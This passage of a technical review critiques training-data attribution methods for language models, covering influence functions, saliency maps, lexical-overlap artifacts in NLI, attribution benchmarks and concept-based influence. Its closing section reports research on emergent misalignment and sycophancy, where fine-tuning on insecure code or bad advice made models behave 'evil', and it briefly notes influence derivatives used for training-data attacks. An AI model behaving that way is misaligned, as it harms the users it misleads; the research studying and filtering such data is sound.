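Han and colleagues then compared the rankings with saliency maps in two experiments. The maps used signed gradient-times-input scores, so a token could count for or against the prediction. From each query, the researchers picked the tokens with the most positive, most negative and median scores.

The first experiment averaged the influence scores of training examples that had the predicted label and contained one of these three tokens. In sentiment analysis, examples containing the most positive token were generally more influential than those containing the other two. In NLI, they were generally less influential.

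In the second experiment, they deleted one of the three tokens from the query, recomputed all the influence scores, and counted how many of the top training examples stayed at the top. They expected deleting the most positive token to cause the biggest change, since that token supports the prediction most. The table gives the share of examples that stayed in the top 0.1% (10 examples) and the top 1% (100 examples).

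| Deleted token | Sentiment, top 0.1% | Sentiment, top 1% | NLI, top 0.1% | NLI, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Median | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most negative | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

The sentiment analysis results were as expected, but in NLI, deleting the most negative token changed the list most. Han and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation agree in sentiment analysis but not in NLI, and suggest that influence functions may suit NLI better.

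The conclusion doesn't follow from the disagreement alone, because either or both methods could be wrong. The table also shows more agreement than this summary suggests. In NLI, deleting either of the high-scoring tokens changed the list far more than deleting the median one, so both methods identify these tokens as important but differ on the direction.

Gradient times input may get the direction wrong. In experiments with BERT by Bastings and colleagues, it often missed planted tokens that could be found using the length of the gradient. Gradient times input was the only saliency method that Han and colleagues compared with influence functions, so their result may apply to that method and not to word scores in general.

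They also don't report how often deleting a token changed the prediction. In a two-class model, the examples that support one label oppose the other. If they scored the examples for the new label whenever the prediction flipped, the old supporters would have dropped to the bottom of the ranking. The low NLI figures might then mostly reflect how often the prediction flipped.

The first experiment has a simpler explanation that favours their general view. "Dreadful" suggests a bad review in almost any sentence, so a query and a training example that share the word have something relevant in common. "Secretary" has no such consistent effect on entailment. Its effect depends on whether and how it matches a word in the other sentence, so we shouldn't expect training examples about secretaries to be influential. The two methods can disagree here even if each is accurate, because NLI depends on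 relations between words and the experiment matches examples by single words.

### The examples behind the passive query

Han and colleagues argue for influential examples most directly with the query about the manager and the secretary, which their model correctly classified as entailment. In a table, they list four training pairs that most supported the prediction and two that most opposed it. The last column gives the number of words in each hypothesis that also occur in its premise.

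| Effect and label | Premise | Hypothesis | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports, entailed | Because you're having fun. | Because you're having fun. | 4 of 4 |
| Supports, entailed | (A remark by Lillian Carter, the president's mother, after a visit) | The president's mother visited. | 3 of 4 |
| Supports, entailed | Inverse price caps. | Inward caps on price. | 2 of 4 |
| Supports, entailed | Do it now, think 'bout it later. | Don't think about it now, just do it. | 5 of 8 |
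| Opposes, not entailed | H'm, yes, that might be, said John. | Yes, that might be the case, said John. | 6 of 8 |
| Opposes, not entailed | (A coalition runs initiatives to teach the public about personal finance and retirement planning) | (Personal finance and retirement planning are themselves the initiatives) | 11 of 12 |

All of these pairs have some lexical overlap, and some also reverse the order of words or spans, as the query does, though none are about managers or secretaries. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the model might be relying on overlap instead of having learned how the passive relates to the active.

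Their suspicion is probably right. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on passives that are not entailed averaged 1% and never exceeded 4%, while every run scored at least 99% on entailed passives. So a correct answer about the manager and the secretary is no evidence that these models understand the passive. Han and colleagues trained on far less data and froze most of the layers, but there is little reason to think this would have taught their model more about passives.

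The 100 runs also show why an explanation has to be checked on the individual model. On active sentences with the names swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, although every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs. A model that got all the active pairs right and called every passive pair entailed would output $+1$, $-1$, $+1$ and $+1$ on the four premises of the running example, so its pairwise effect at the query would be $1 - 1 - 0 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. This model combines voice and order, but incorrectly, while a model that relies on overlap alone has a pairwise effect of 0. High-overlap pairs could rank highest for both models.

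None of the six training pairs has a passive premise like the query's, but a model that understood passives might produce a similar list. There may have been few such premises to find, since *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) notes that examples which require an understanding of the passive voice are rare in MNLI. BERT could also have learned about the passive from its pretraining text, which the ranking didn't cover. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT most likely had access to information about subjects and objects before fine-tuning, and that MNLI didn't make clear how to use it for inference.

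Some of the six pairs may rank highly just because they are odd. "Inverse price caps" hardly entails "Inward caps on price", and the hypothesis about John seems to follow from its premise despite its label. A model is likely to fit such pairs badly, which gives them large gradients. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, warn that training examples with unusually large gradients can dominate the rankings for many queries. We would therefore want to know whether these six pairs also ranked highest for unrelated HANS queries, which the 2020 paper doesn't report.

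### A curve for lexical overlap

Reading a few examples leaves a lot to the reader's judgment, so Han and colleagues also devised a quantitative measure. McCoy and colleagues had inferred from models' lopsided answers over thousands of HANS pairs that the models rely on overlap, but this doesn't show how much a model relied on it for any one pair. The new measure applies to single predictions. It assumes that if the model uses an artifact on a query, the most influential training examples will contain that artifact, whether they support the prediction or oppose it.

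For each query, they fitted a curve to the training set:

$$r(z) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\, s(z) + \beta_2\, s(z)^2.$$

Here $r(z)$ is the lexical overlap of training example $z$, and $s(z)$ is its rescaled influence score. A positive $\beta_2$ means the curve is U-shaped, with more overlap at both ends of the ranking than in the middle. $\beta_2$ should be about zero for an irrelevant feature.

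They used the same method for negation, another known artifact, which tends to occur with non-entailment. To see how the two artifacts compete, they took the entailed HANS pairs and added a negation to each hypothesis, which changed the correct label to "not entailed". The table gives the average values of $\beta_2$, in thousandths.

| Queries | Lexical overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS pairs that the model called entailed | 3.28 | – |
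| HANS pairs that the model called not entailed | 3.30 | – |
| 50 ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.65 | – |
| HANS pairs before adding the negation | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| HANS pairs after adding the negation | 0.53 | +0.27 |

Ignoring the linear term, a value of 0.0033 means that an example 10 standard deviations from the mean has a fitted overlap 33 percentage points higher than an example at the mean. At one standard deviation, the difference is a third of a percentage point. The result therefore depends heavily on a few extreme examples.

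Han and colleagues draw three conclusions from the table, and each has a problem.

The first is that the model still recognizes the overlap when it predicts "not entailed", since $\beta_2$ is about the same for both predictions. But $\beta_2$ can't depend on which label the model predicted. In a two-class model, any change that makes one label more likely makes the other less likely, so the gradients of the loss for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions. After rescaling, the influence scores for one label are the scores for the other with the signs reversed. This reverses the sign of $\beta_1$ but leaves $\beta_2$ unchanged, because $(-s)^2 = s^2$. So $\beta_2$ doesn't show whether overlap pushed the model towards its prediction or away from it. A model that relied on overlap alone would have labeled every HANS pair entailed. Something else must have outweighed the overlap on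 the pairs this model labeled not entailed, yet $\beta_2$ was just as high on those pairs.

The second conclusion is that the model relies less on overlap for ordinary pairs, where $\beta_2$ is about a fifth as large. But every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise, and ordinary MNLI hypotheses usually don't. If training examples score highly because they resemble the query, $\beta_2$ will be smaller for ordinary pairs whether or not the model uses overlap.

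The spread of the scores also affects $\beta_2$. Suppose the most extreme examples for two queries have the same overlap, 30 points above the average, but lie 10 standard deviations from the mean for one query and 20 for the other. A curve through them has a $\beta_2$ of about 0.003 for the first query and 0.00075 for the second. A difference in spread could therefore produce most of the gap between HANS and MNLI.

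*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* provides better evidence for this conclusion. It reports that models fine-tuned on MNLI were right on 93.6% of non-entailed MNLI pairs with an overlap above 80%, compared with 56.2% of non-entailed HANS pairs. A model that relied on overlap alone would do badly on both. So Han and colleagues are probably right that overlap matters less for ordinary pairs, but we can learn this from the models' answers without influence scores.

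Han and colleagues' third conclusion is that negation and overlap compete. Their evidence is that adding a negation raised $\beta_2$ for negation and lowered it for overlap. In their example, the premise is "The lawyers saw the professor behind the bankers", and the hypothesis changes from "The lawyers saw the professor" to "The lawyers did not see the professor". All five words of the original hypothesis are in the premise, but only four of the seven in the new one are. Adding the negation therefore removed much of the overlap, which could lower $\beta_2$ for overlap even if the artifacts don't compete. Han and colleagues don't report what the model answered on the negated pairs, so we can't compare the change in $\beta_2$ with a change in behaviour.

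### An artifact that already had a name

Lexical overlap is a relation between two sentences, so scores for individual words represent it badly, while whole examples can display it because they include both sentences and the label. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* that even a successful saliency map would highlight every token of a HANS pair, because every hypothesis word is also in the premise. In a training pair some words match and others don't, so a reader can notice the matches.

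But a training pair also displays every other relation between its sentences. A reader of the six pairs above could just as easily pick out short fragments, reversed word order or reported speech. Han and colleagues looked for overlap because McCoy and colleagues had already proposed it as the main artifact, and took negation from the same paper. Pezeshkpour and colleagues make this criticism too, and add that a person still has to work out what makes an influential example influential. The experiments show how someone might test for a suspected artifact, but not that reading influential examples would reveal one that nobody had suspected.

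Han and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions don't explicitly reveal which interactions between words or spans informed a prediction. They present the method as a way to test hypotheses about artifacts after training. They caution that an artifact among the top examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence, and they recommend testing a larger set of possible artifacts.

Even "necessary" may be too strong, because a model could use an artifact that is missing from the top of the ranking. If the model learned a pattern from thousands of redundant examples, each of them may have a low score, as in the earlier calculation with ten copies, and unrelated outliers could then rank highest.

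A later experiment by Han and Tsvetkov avoids some of these problems. They imagined training BERT to distinguish short sentences from long ones, with an extra token at the start of each sentence. In most cases, say 90%, token A came before a short sentence and token B before a long one. For a long query beginning with B, they compared the influence of long training sentences beginning with B with that of long training sentences beginning with A. Both groups have the same label, so the label can't explain any difference between them. Han and Tsvetkov also replaced the influence function with the cosine between gradients, which ignores gradient magnitude and so stops large gradients from dominating.

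For a typical query, the sentences beginning with B scored 0.15 higher on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Han and Tsvetkov conjecture that this difference reflects the token's influence on the model's decisions, and they use it as a second training loss to make the model ignore such tokens. The comparison is much cleaner than the fitted curve, but, as Han and Tsvetkov acknowledge, someone must still suspect the token first. The sentences beginning with B might also have similar gradients partly because they resemble the query.

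### HILDIF and a stronger version of the claim

Some later work describes the 2020 results in stronger terms. Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, write that Han and colleagues showed that influence functions "can capture key fine-grained interactions among input words". The original paper gives these interactions as the reason to expect saliency maps to fail at NLI, but none of its experiments measures one. The researchers tested for only one relation between the sentences, lexical overlap, which they had chosen in advance.

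HILDIF itself is a method for repairing a classifier with human help. Zylberajch and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and then did the following:

1. They took five pairs from the MNLI validation set as queries. In the main version they chose these by hand to include lexical overlap or a hypothesis copied from one stretch of the premise. Three of the five also reverse the order of names or phrases.
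2. For each query, they found the 10 or 20 training examples that would most reduce its loss if they had more weight.
3. One expert rated how similar each example was to the query, from 1 to 5, where "similar" meant that the two shared the same kind of heuristic or artifact.
4. They made ten new versions of the example for each point of the rating, by swapping in synonyms or by translating the text into another language and back.
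5. They fine-tuned the model on the new versions.

For the second step they used FastIF (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020), a faster way to find influential examples. FastIF first selects the training examples closest to the query in the model's internal representations, and computes influence scores only for those. Zylberajch and colleagues mention scoring 5,000 examples per query. With a selection of that size, Guo and colleagues found that FastIF kept only about 20% of the examples that a search of the full training set ranked as most influential. If HILDIF used the same kind of selection, the expert never saw most of the top examples in the full ranking, and those the expert did see had already been selected for their similarity to the query.

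The table gives accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs, with 20 influential examples per query, averaged over three training runs. Each column covers one of the three rules that HANS tests. In the second, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and in the third it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

| Fine-tuning | Overlap | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
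|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| Influential examples for random queries | 1.1% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| Influential examples for chosen queries | 4.0% | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| Chosen queries and new versions | 3.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Random queries, new versions and ratings | 2.1% | 4.2% | 19.2% |
| Chosen queries, new versions and ratings | 20.8% | 18.8% | 41.6% |

The full method, in the last row, raised overall accuracy on HANS from about 51% to 61%, although accuracy on entailed pairs fell by 1 to 8 points. The overall accuracy is still not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve.

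Most of the improvement depended on human knowledge of the artifacts. Fine-tuning on influential examples for random queries had almost no effect, although Guo and colleagues had reported a modest gain on HANS from a similar procedure. Ratings also helped little when the queries were random. Zylberajch and colleagues suggest that these examples were hard to compare because they fitted either several heuristics or no relevant one. With hand-picked queries, most of the influential examples shared the query's heuristic, and the expert could easily spot those that didn't.

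Measuring what influence scores contributed would require repeating the procedure with examples from another source, such as a search for similar text, given to the expert instead. HILDIF's eight configurations don't include this comparison. HILDIF also doesn't report accuracy on passives separately, so the improvement on lexical overlap doesn't show that the model had learned how voice and word order combine. The model could have become more likely to answer "not entailed" whenever the word order changed, which would make it wrong about the manager and the secretary.

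## Finding the words and concepts that matter inside training examples

Even in the six short pairs that Han and colleagues listed, it is hard to tell which features made the examples influential. With longer texts, it can be nearly impossible. In a user study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, nine graduate students looked for words that the researchers had planted in film reviews to give away the label. The students could also test their own inputs on the model. When they saw only the most influential training reviews, they named the right words 3.7% of the time, and most gave up early.

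Combining the two kinds of attribution is useful in practice because training-data attribution finds the influential examples, and feature attribution then finds the parts that made them influential.

### Differentiating the influence score

Koh and Liang supplied the basic tool in their 2017 paper. In the influence score $I(z,q)$, only the gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ depends on the training example's input $x$. Differentiating the score with respect to that input gives

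$$\nabla_x I(z,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The last factor is a mixed derivative with respect to the parameters and the input. It measures how the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters changes when the example's input changes. For text, $\nabla_x I$ has one number for each component of each token's embedding, and combining these numbers gives a score per token. Changing the example's input by a small amount $\delta$ should lower the query's loss by about $\nabla_x I \cdot \delta/n$.

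In the model that learned the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the influence of a training number $y$ for the query 5 is $-2(3-y)$, so its derivative with respect to $y$ is 2 for all four numbers. Raising any of them by 0.4 raises the mean by 0.1 and lowers the query's loss by about 0.2. This is true even of the 3, whose influence is zero. The derivative therefore measures how much changing the input would change the score, not how much the existing input contributed to it. Saliency maps built from plain gradients have the same problem, and the same remedies, such as integrated gradients, apply here.

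Koh and Liang used the derivative to design attacks on training data. Pezeshkpour and colleagues use it for explanation, in one version of what they call training-feature attribution. Other versions find the examples by a simpler method or score their tokens differently. Users can view the results as a heatmap over each influential example. Artifacts made of single words are easier to find by taking the highest-scoring token from each of the most and least influential examples and counting which tokens recur. A third option is to train a simple classifier to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential by their words alone, then look at the words with the largest weights.

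### Rediscovering known artifacts

Pezeshkpour and colleagues first tested these methods on artifacts that other researchers had reported. Some reviews in the IMDB film-review dataset contain the reviewer's rating, such as "8/10". The researchers trained BERT on 5,000 reviews, then replaced the rating with its opposite in 100 test reviews that contained one. This flipped 34% of the predictions, so the model was using the ratings.

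They then checked how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five tokens for a test review. The best saliency map of the review itself, which used integrated gradients, reached 78%. Training-feature attribution reached 98% when it combined gradients with relative influence, a version of the influence function that penalizes examples with a large effect on the model as a whole. It reached 99% without an influence function, by finding the training reviews closest to the test review in the model's internal representations and training the word classifier on those. But some other combinations did worse than the saliency map, the lowest at 48%.

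Lexical overlap in NLI is a better test of the claim about interactions, because overlap is a relation between two sentences. The researchers trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI examples and selected HANS pairs that it misclassified as entailment. They then checked whether the highest-scoring token in each training pair that a method retrieved appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis. It did in 71.6% and 80.9% of cases for two versions that retrieve training pairs by similarity, but in 37.9% and 39.5% for two that use relative influence. The random baseline was 16.7%.

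These figures are hard to interpret. Relative influence already scored 32.0% when every token in the retrieved pairs had equal weight, so scoring the tokens added only 6 to 8 points. Retrieval by similarity has no such baseline. Pairs similar to a HANS query may contain more shared words, so even a poor token score would often pick one. As with "Rodney" in Sun's example, highlighting a shared word doesn't show that the match matters.

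In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that the influential examples for wrong answers often had the same form as the query, such as "Is X the same as Y?" The word classifier supported this observation. For half of the queries containing "same", it ranked that word among the ten with the largest weights. The researchers then changed the queries to "Is X different from Y?", which should have reversed every answer but reversed only 23%. In this case, reading training examples did suggest a pattern that nobody had named, but the researchers had to change the queries to confirm it.

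In the user study, a saliency map of the query raised the students' accuracy from 3.7% to 31.6%, and training-feature attribution raised it to 47.0%. Students using training-feature attribution also worked longer (10.1 minutes compared with about 8) and ran more inputs through the model. With nine participants, the difference in accuracy between the saliency map and training-feature attribution could easily be due to chance. The planted artifacts were adjectives, first names and pronouns, so the study supports using highlights to find single words but did not test combinations.

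### Linking query words to training words

Training-feature attribution explains which words in a training example matter, but for the query as a whole. Other methods also divide up the query. TracIn-WE, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by applying TracIn only to the word embeddings, the table with one row of parameters for each word. A word's row has a zero gradient in any example that doesn't contain the word. So the score is a sum over the words that the query and the training example share:

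$$\sum_i \eta_i \sum_{w\,\in\, q\,\cap\, z} \nabla_{E_w}L(q,\theta_i)^\top\,\nabla_{E_w}L(z,\theta_i),$$

where $E_w$ is the row for word $w$, $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate.

Suppose the training data contained the pair "The report was written by the committee" and "The committee wrote the report". This pair illustrates the rule needed for the query about the manager and the secretary. All of its influence on that query has to come through the tokens they share, which are "the", "was", "by", punctuation and the special tokens that BERT adds to every input. That influence may well be large, because the gradient for "by" depends on the rest of the sentence. But the breakdown would attribute influence to "by" without showing that the order of the names mattered.

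*Pair the Dots* (2020) describes a method that allows the words to differ. It first picks a query word $w$ with a high gradient-based saliency score $S_w(q)$. It then computes the influence of each training example on that score instead of on the loss:

$$\frac{dS_w(q)}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla_\theta S_w(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Finally, it replaces one word at a time in the training example with an "unknown" token to see which replacement changes the result most. In one case, a sentiment classifier misreads a sentence saying that "the best way" to enjoy a film is to expect less of it. The most salient word is "best", and the training examples behind its salience include "another best of the year selection". This suggests that the model hasn't separated two uses of "best", which is helpful to someone repairing the classifier. To confirm it, one would have to retrain the model without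 those examples and see if "best" becomes less salient.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, score spans of any length in the training text. Write $z^-$ for a training example with a span masked. With the sign convention used for $I$ above, the influence of that span on the whole query is

$$\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\bigl[\nabla L(z) - \nabla L(z^-)\bigr].$$

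They also mask a span in the query, giving $q^-$, and score the link between the two spans:

$$\bigl[\nabla L(q) - \nabla L(q^-)\bigr]^\top H^{-1}\bigl[\nabla L(z) - \nabla L(z^-)\bigr].$$

The researchers tested these scores, and versions that need less computation because they omit the Hessian, on reviews that express opinions about several things, such as good service and bad food. They report that scoring spans worked better than scoring whole examples. They propose measuring success by how similar the model's representations of the two spans are. High similarity makes an explanation easy to follow, but doesn't establish that the training span affected the prediction.

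Multiplying out the second formula gives

$$I(z,q) - I(z,q^-) - I(z^-,q) + I(z^-,q^-),$$

which has exactly the form of the pairwise effect that measures an interaction. But one of the two features is in the query and the other is in the training example. A large value means that the training span matters more when the query span is present. Whether the query's voice and the order of its names interact is a separate matter, and to find out one would have to mask two parts of the query, separately and together. Influence functions could handle this, since a pairwise effect is a differentiable function of the parameters just as a saliency score is. These methods, however, divide the query into single words or spans.

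### The same two models, seen from the training data

Scores for single words can't tell the product model from the adding model, whether the words are in the query or in the training data. To check this for the training data, we write the product model as $f = w\,ab$ and the adding model as $f = ua + vb$, where $w$, $u$ and $v$ are trainable weights. We use a training pair that is labeled "entailed" and has the same features as the query, so $a' = b' = -1$. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the Hessian and multiply the gradients of the outputs rather than those of the losses. The influence score is then $ab\,a'b'$ in the product model and $aa' + bb'$ in the adding model. The table shows how this score changes when we set features of the training pair to zero.

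| Features kept in the training pair | Product model | Adding model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 2 |
| Voice only | 0 | 1 |
| Order only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In both models, erasing the voice alone from the full training pair lowers the score by 1, and so does erasing the order alone. Multiplying each feature by its derivative also gives 1 for each feature in both models. A heatmap over the training pair would therefore look the same for both models.

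The pairwise effect of the two training features, computed from the table, again distinguishes the two models. It is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for the product model and $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$ for the adding model. One could therefore look for interactions inside training examples by erasing two spans together and separately. But this result depends on using gradients of the output. The gradient of the ordinary loss also contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. Because $p$ depends nonlinearly on both features, the pairwise effect then isn't zero even for the adding model.

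### Why averaging over a document hides the evidence

The factor $1-p$ also matters for finding the right training documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark. They made up the benchmark's facts, so they know where each one came from. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on documents that contain these facts. In one task, each document describes an invented function that returns the same value for every input. The function names and values are new tokens, so they can't have appeared in pretraining. The queries are questions about a function's output, in wording that the documents never use.

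The researchers varied the number of documents per fact, $N$, from 1 to 50. They measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked documents in the training set. With 50 functions, a random ranking would score 0.02. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, TRAK, which compares compressed gradients of the model's outputs, fell from 0.88 to 0.07, and EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45. In another version, they added one-line decoys that copy the query's wording and end in the right answer but are about a different function. TRAK dropped to almost zero and EK-FAC averaged 0.06, while BM25 never went below 0.89.

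To find out why, Yu and colleagues split each document's score by token, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* had done for display. In each layer, the gradient of a document's loss is a sum of contributions $g_{\ell,t}$ from its token positions $t$. The influence score is therefore also a sum, in which position $t$ contributes

$$\tau_t = \sum_\ell \nabla_{\theta_\ell} L(q)^\top H_\ell^{-1}\, g_{\ell,t}.$$

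This is not the effect of deleting the token, because the model's state at each position already contains information from the text before it.

Usually only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the rest add noise. Suppose 10 of a document's 240 tokens each contribute 3, while the other contributions are random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The document's average is about 0.125. Irrelevant documents average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.065, so about 65 out of 2,450 would score higher. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens separates them well, because the relevant document then gets about 3 and a typical irrelevant one about 2.1. This fails if the important tokens contribute only 1 each, because then the top ten are mostly noise.

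The usual training loss makes that failure likely. Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

Once the model has learned a fact and predicts its answer token with a probability of 0.99, cross-entropy shrinks that token's gradient a hundredfold. As a result, the tokens that best teach the fact get the least weight. Using the log-odds instead removes this shrinkage. For a model with two classes, this amounts to using the gradient of the output, as in the calculation with the product and adding models.

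The table gives average recall with 50 facts. "Routing rules" is a second task, described below.

| Task | Method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Gradient similarity | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with decoys | Gradient similarity | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
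| Functions with decoys | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules | Gradient similarity | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, averaged over all tasks and settings. They fix a length bias as well as noise from irrelevant tokens. The decoys are about 12 tokens long and the real documents well over 200, so dividing by length favours the decoys. With the log-odds, summing all the token scores instead of averaging them raised gradient similarity from 0.05 to 0.85 on that task, without selecting any tokens.

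### Retrieval and retraining come apart

The model learned by minimizing cross-entropy, so the effect of removing a document depends on the cross-entropy gradient, including the factor $1-p$. In the earlier calculation with ten copies of one example, each copy's small gradient correctly reflected how little its removal would change. A log-odds score no longer estimates that effect, but it may still be better for finding all the documents that taught a fact, since a cross-entropy score can miss them when their gradients are small.

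A retraining test supports this reading. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on about 1.5 million examples that express facts from Wikipedia. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for 50 facts, retrained the model with eight random seeds, and measured how far accuracy on those facts fell. Using the log-odds, accuracy fell by 40 points instead of 8 for TRAK, 44 instead of 30 for EK-FAC, and 22 instead of 7 for gradient similarity. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference.

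Yet removing every example that annotators marked as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. BM25 found 76% of those examples, and removing the examples it selected lowered accuracy by 15 points. So the examples that state a fact can be largely different from the ones the model's answer depends on. The model apparently learns the general form of an answer from some of the influential examples, because removing them also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind, by 8 to 15 points. Recall on the benchmark is therefore an incomplete measure of attribution, even though the facts are invented and the model could only have learned them from the training documents.

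### The routing rules as a test of interactions

In the benchmark's second task, each rule sorts one category of objects into two queues, called Cedar and Birch. Each object has four properties, and only one of them determines its queue. For example, a suitcase might go to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar if it doesn't, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each training document states the rule and lists eight worked cases. The query uses a new noun and a new combination of properties: a valise that is torn and heavy, has a red strap and isn't locked.

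This task resembles the running example because the category and the property together are supposed to decide the answer. With both changes, most methods had their lowest recall on this task. No gradient method exceeded a recall of 0.32 in its standard form. With both changes, EK-FAC averaged 0.55, and no other gradient method averaged more than 0.35. The six methods in the overall comparison gained between 12 and 36 points on this task. BM25 had a recall of 1.00.

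BM25's perfect score points to a weakness in the design. Every category has its own property words, so red straps occur only in documents about luggage. A model could learn "red strap, so Birch" without using the category. With the properties as features, each rule would be a main effect. A clean test would reuse a property with opposite outcomes, so that a red strap sent luggage to Birch and parcels to Cedar. Neither the category nor the property alone would then predict the queue, and matching words such as "strap" would no longer be enough to find the right documents.

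The results also suggest that finding a rule's documents is different from explaining how the model applies the rule. EK-FAC with both changes was better at finding the documents when the model followed the rule less reliably. Its recall was 0.80 with 3 documents per rule and 0.20 with 30. To measure how reliably the model followed the rule, Yu and colleagues compared how often its answer changed when the deciding property changed and when an irrelevant one did. The difference was 39 percentage points with 3 documents per rule and 77 with 30.

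The highlighted tokens don't show the rule either. The top positions tend to be item names with cross-entropy and the outcome words, "Cedar" and "Birch", with the log-odds. In one case, switching to the log-odds moved a relevant document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. But a reader who sees "Birch" highlighted learns which answer the document supports, and still has to read the document to find the strap. The gradient at that position may contain the information about the strap, since the model's state there reflects the preceding text, but a score per token doesn't separate it out.

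These experiments cover only single-token answers and models that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on one task. The fine-tuned models also lost much of their general knowledge. Three of them scored between 20% and 34% on a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 49.5% for the original model. Computing time is another limitation, since the job that produced the EK-FAC scores for 5,000 candidate documents took 39 hours on one GPU, while BM25 takes seconds.

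### Replacing the query with a concept

Some questions about a model aren't about particular words at all. A developer may want to know which training data made a model sycophantic, and no single reply contains everything that makes it so. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replace the query's loss with a direction inside the model. Let $a_\ell(q)$ be the list of numbers that layer $\ell$ computes for the query, and let $v$ be a direction in that layer that stands for a concept. The direction can come from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks these states down into many features that are often interpretable. The strength of the concept is $f_v(q) = v^\top a_\ell(q)$, and the effect of giving a training example more weight is

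$$\frac{df_v(q)}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla_\theta f_v(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

This is their score, apart from the sign convention. It has the same form as the score in *Pair the Dots*, but with a concept in place of a salient word.

Kowal and colleagues also derive versions that need less compute by replacing matrices with the identity. They first replace the Hessian, then the matrix that links changes in the query's internal state to changes in the training example's. This leaves $v^\top\nabla_{a_\ell}L(z)$, which measures how far the loss on the training example pulls the model along the concept's direction. They relate it to a simpler quantity, projection difference, which compares the concept's strength in the training response with its strength in the model's own response to the same prompt. The simplest version, the vector filter, measures only the concept's strength in the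 training example. It keeps nothing of the influence function, so it finds text that expresses the concept whether or not training on that text would change the model.

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in other areas too. Kowal and colleagues built four training sets, each half harmless and half harmful: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each and ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction. They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, trained again, and used another language model to rate the results.

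On all four sets, filtering by Concept Influence changed the evil rating more reliably than filtering by ordinary influence functions. Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the rating substantially for every method. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model more "evil" than training on everything. With insecure code, the full set produced a rating of about 1 out of 100, and a small selected subset produced a rating about ten times as high. For sycophancy, however, the projection difference, which takes less computation, did best on the opinions and the medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths problems, where the harmful examples contain mistakes but don't sound evil.

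The timings for scoring 1,000 examples show the trade-off:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The last two figures leave out the cost of estimating the inverse Hessian.

On real data, the vector filter worked best, even though it needed the least compute. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on conversations from the OpenAssistant project raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score with an evil rating of 0.8. This result is useful for cleaning datasets, but it is weaker evidence about attribution, because a good detector of nasty text could achieve the same without tracing the model's behavior to its cause.

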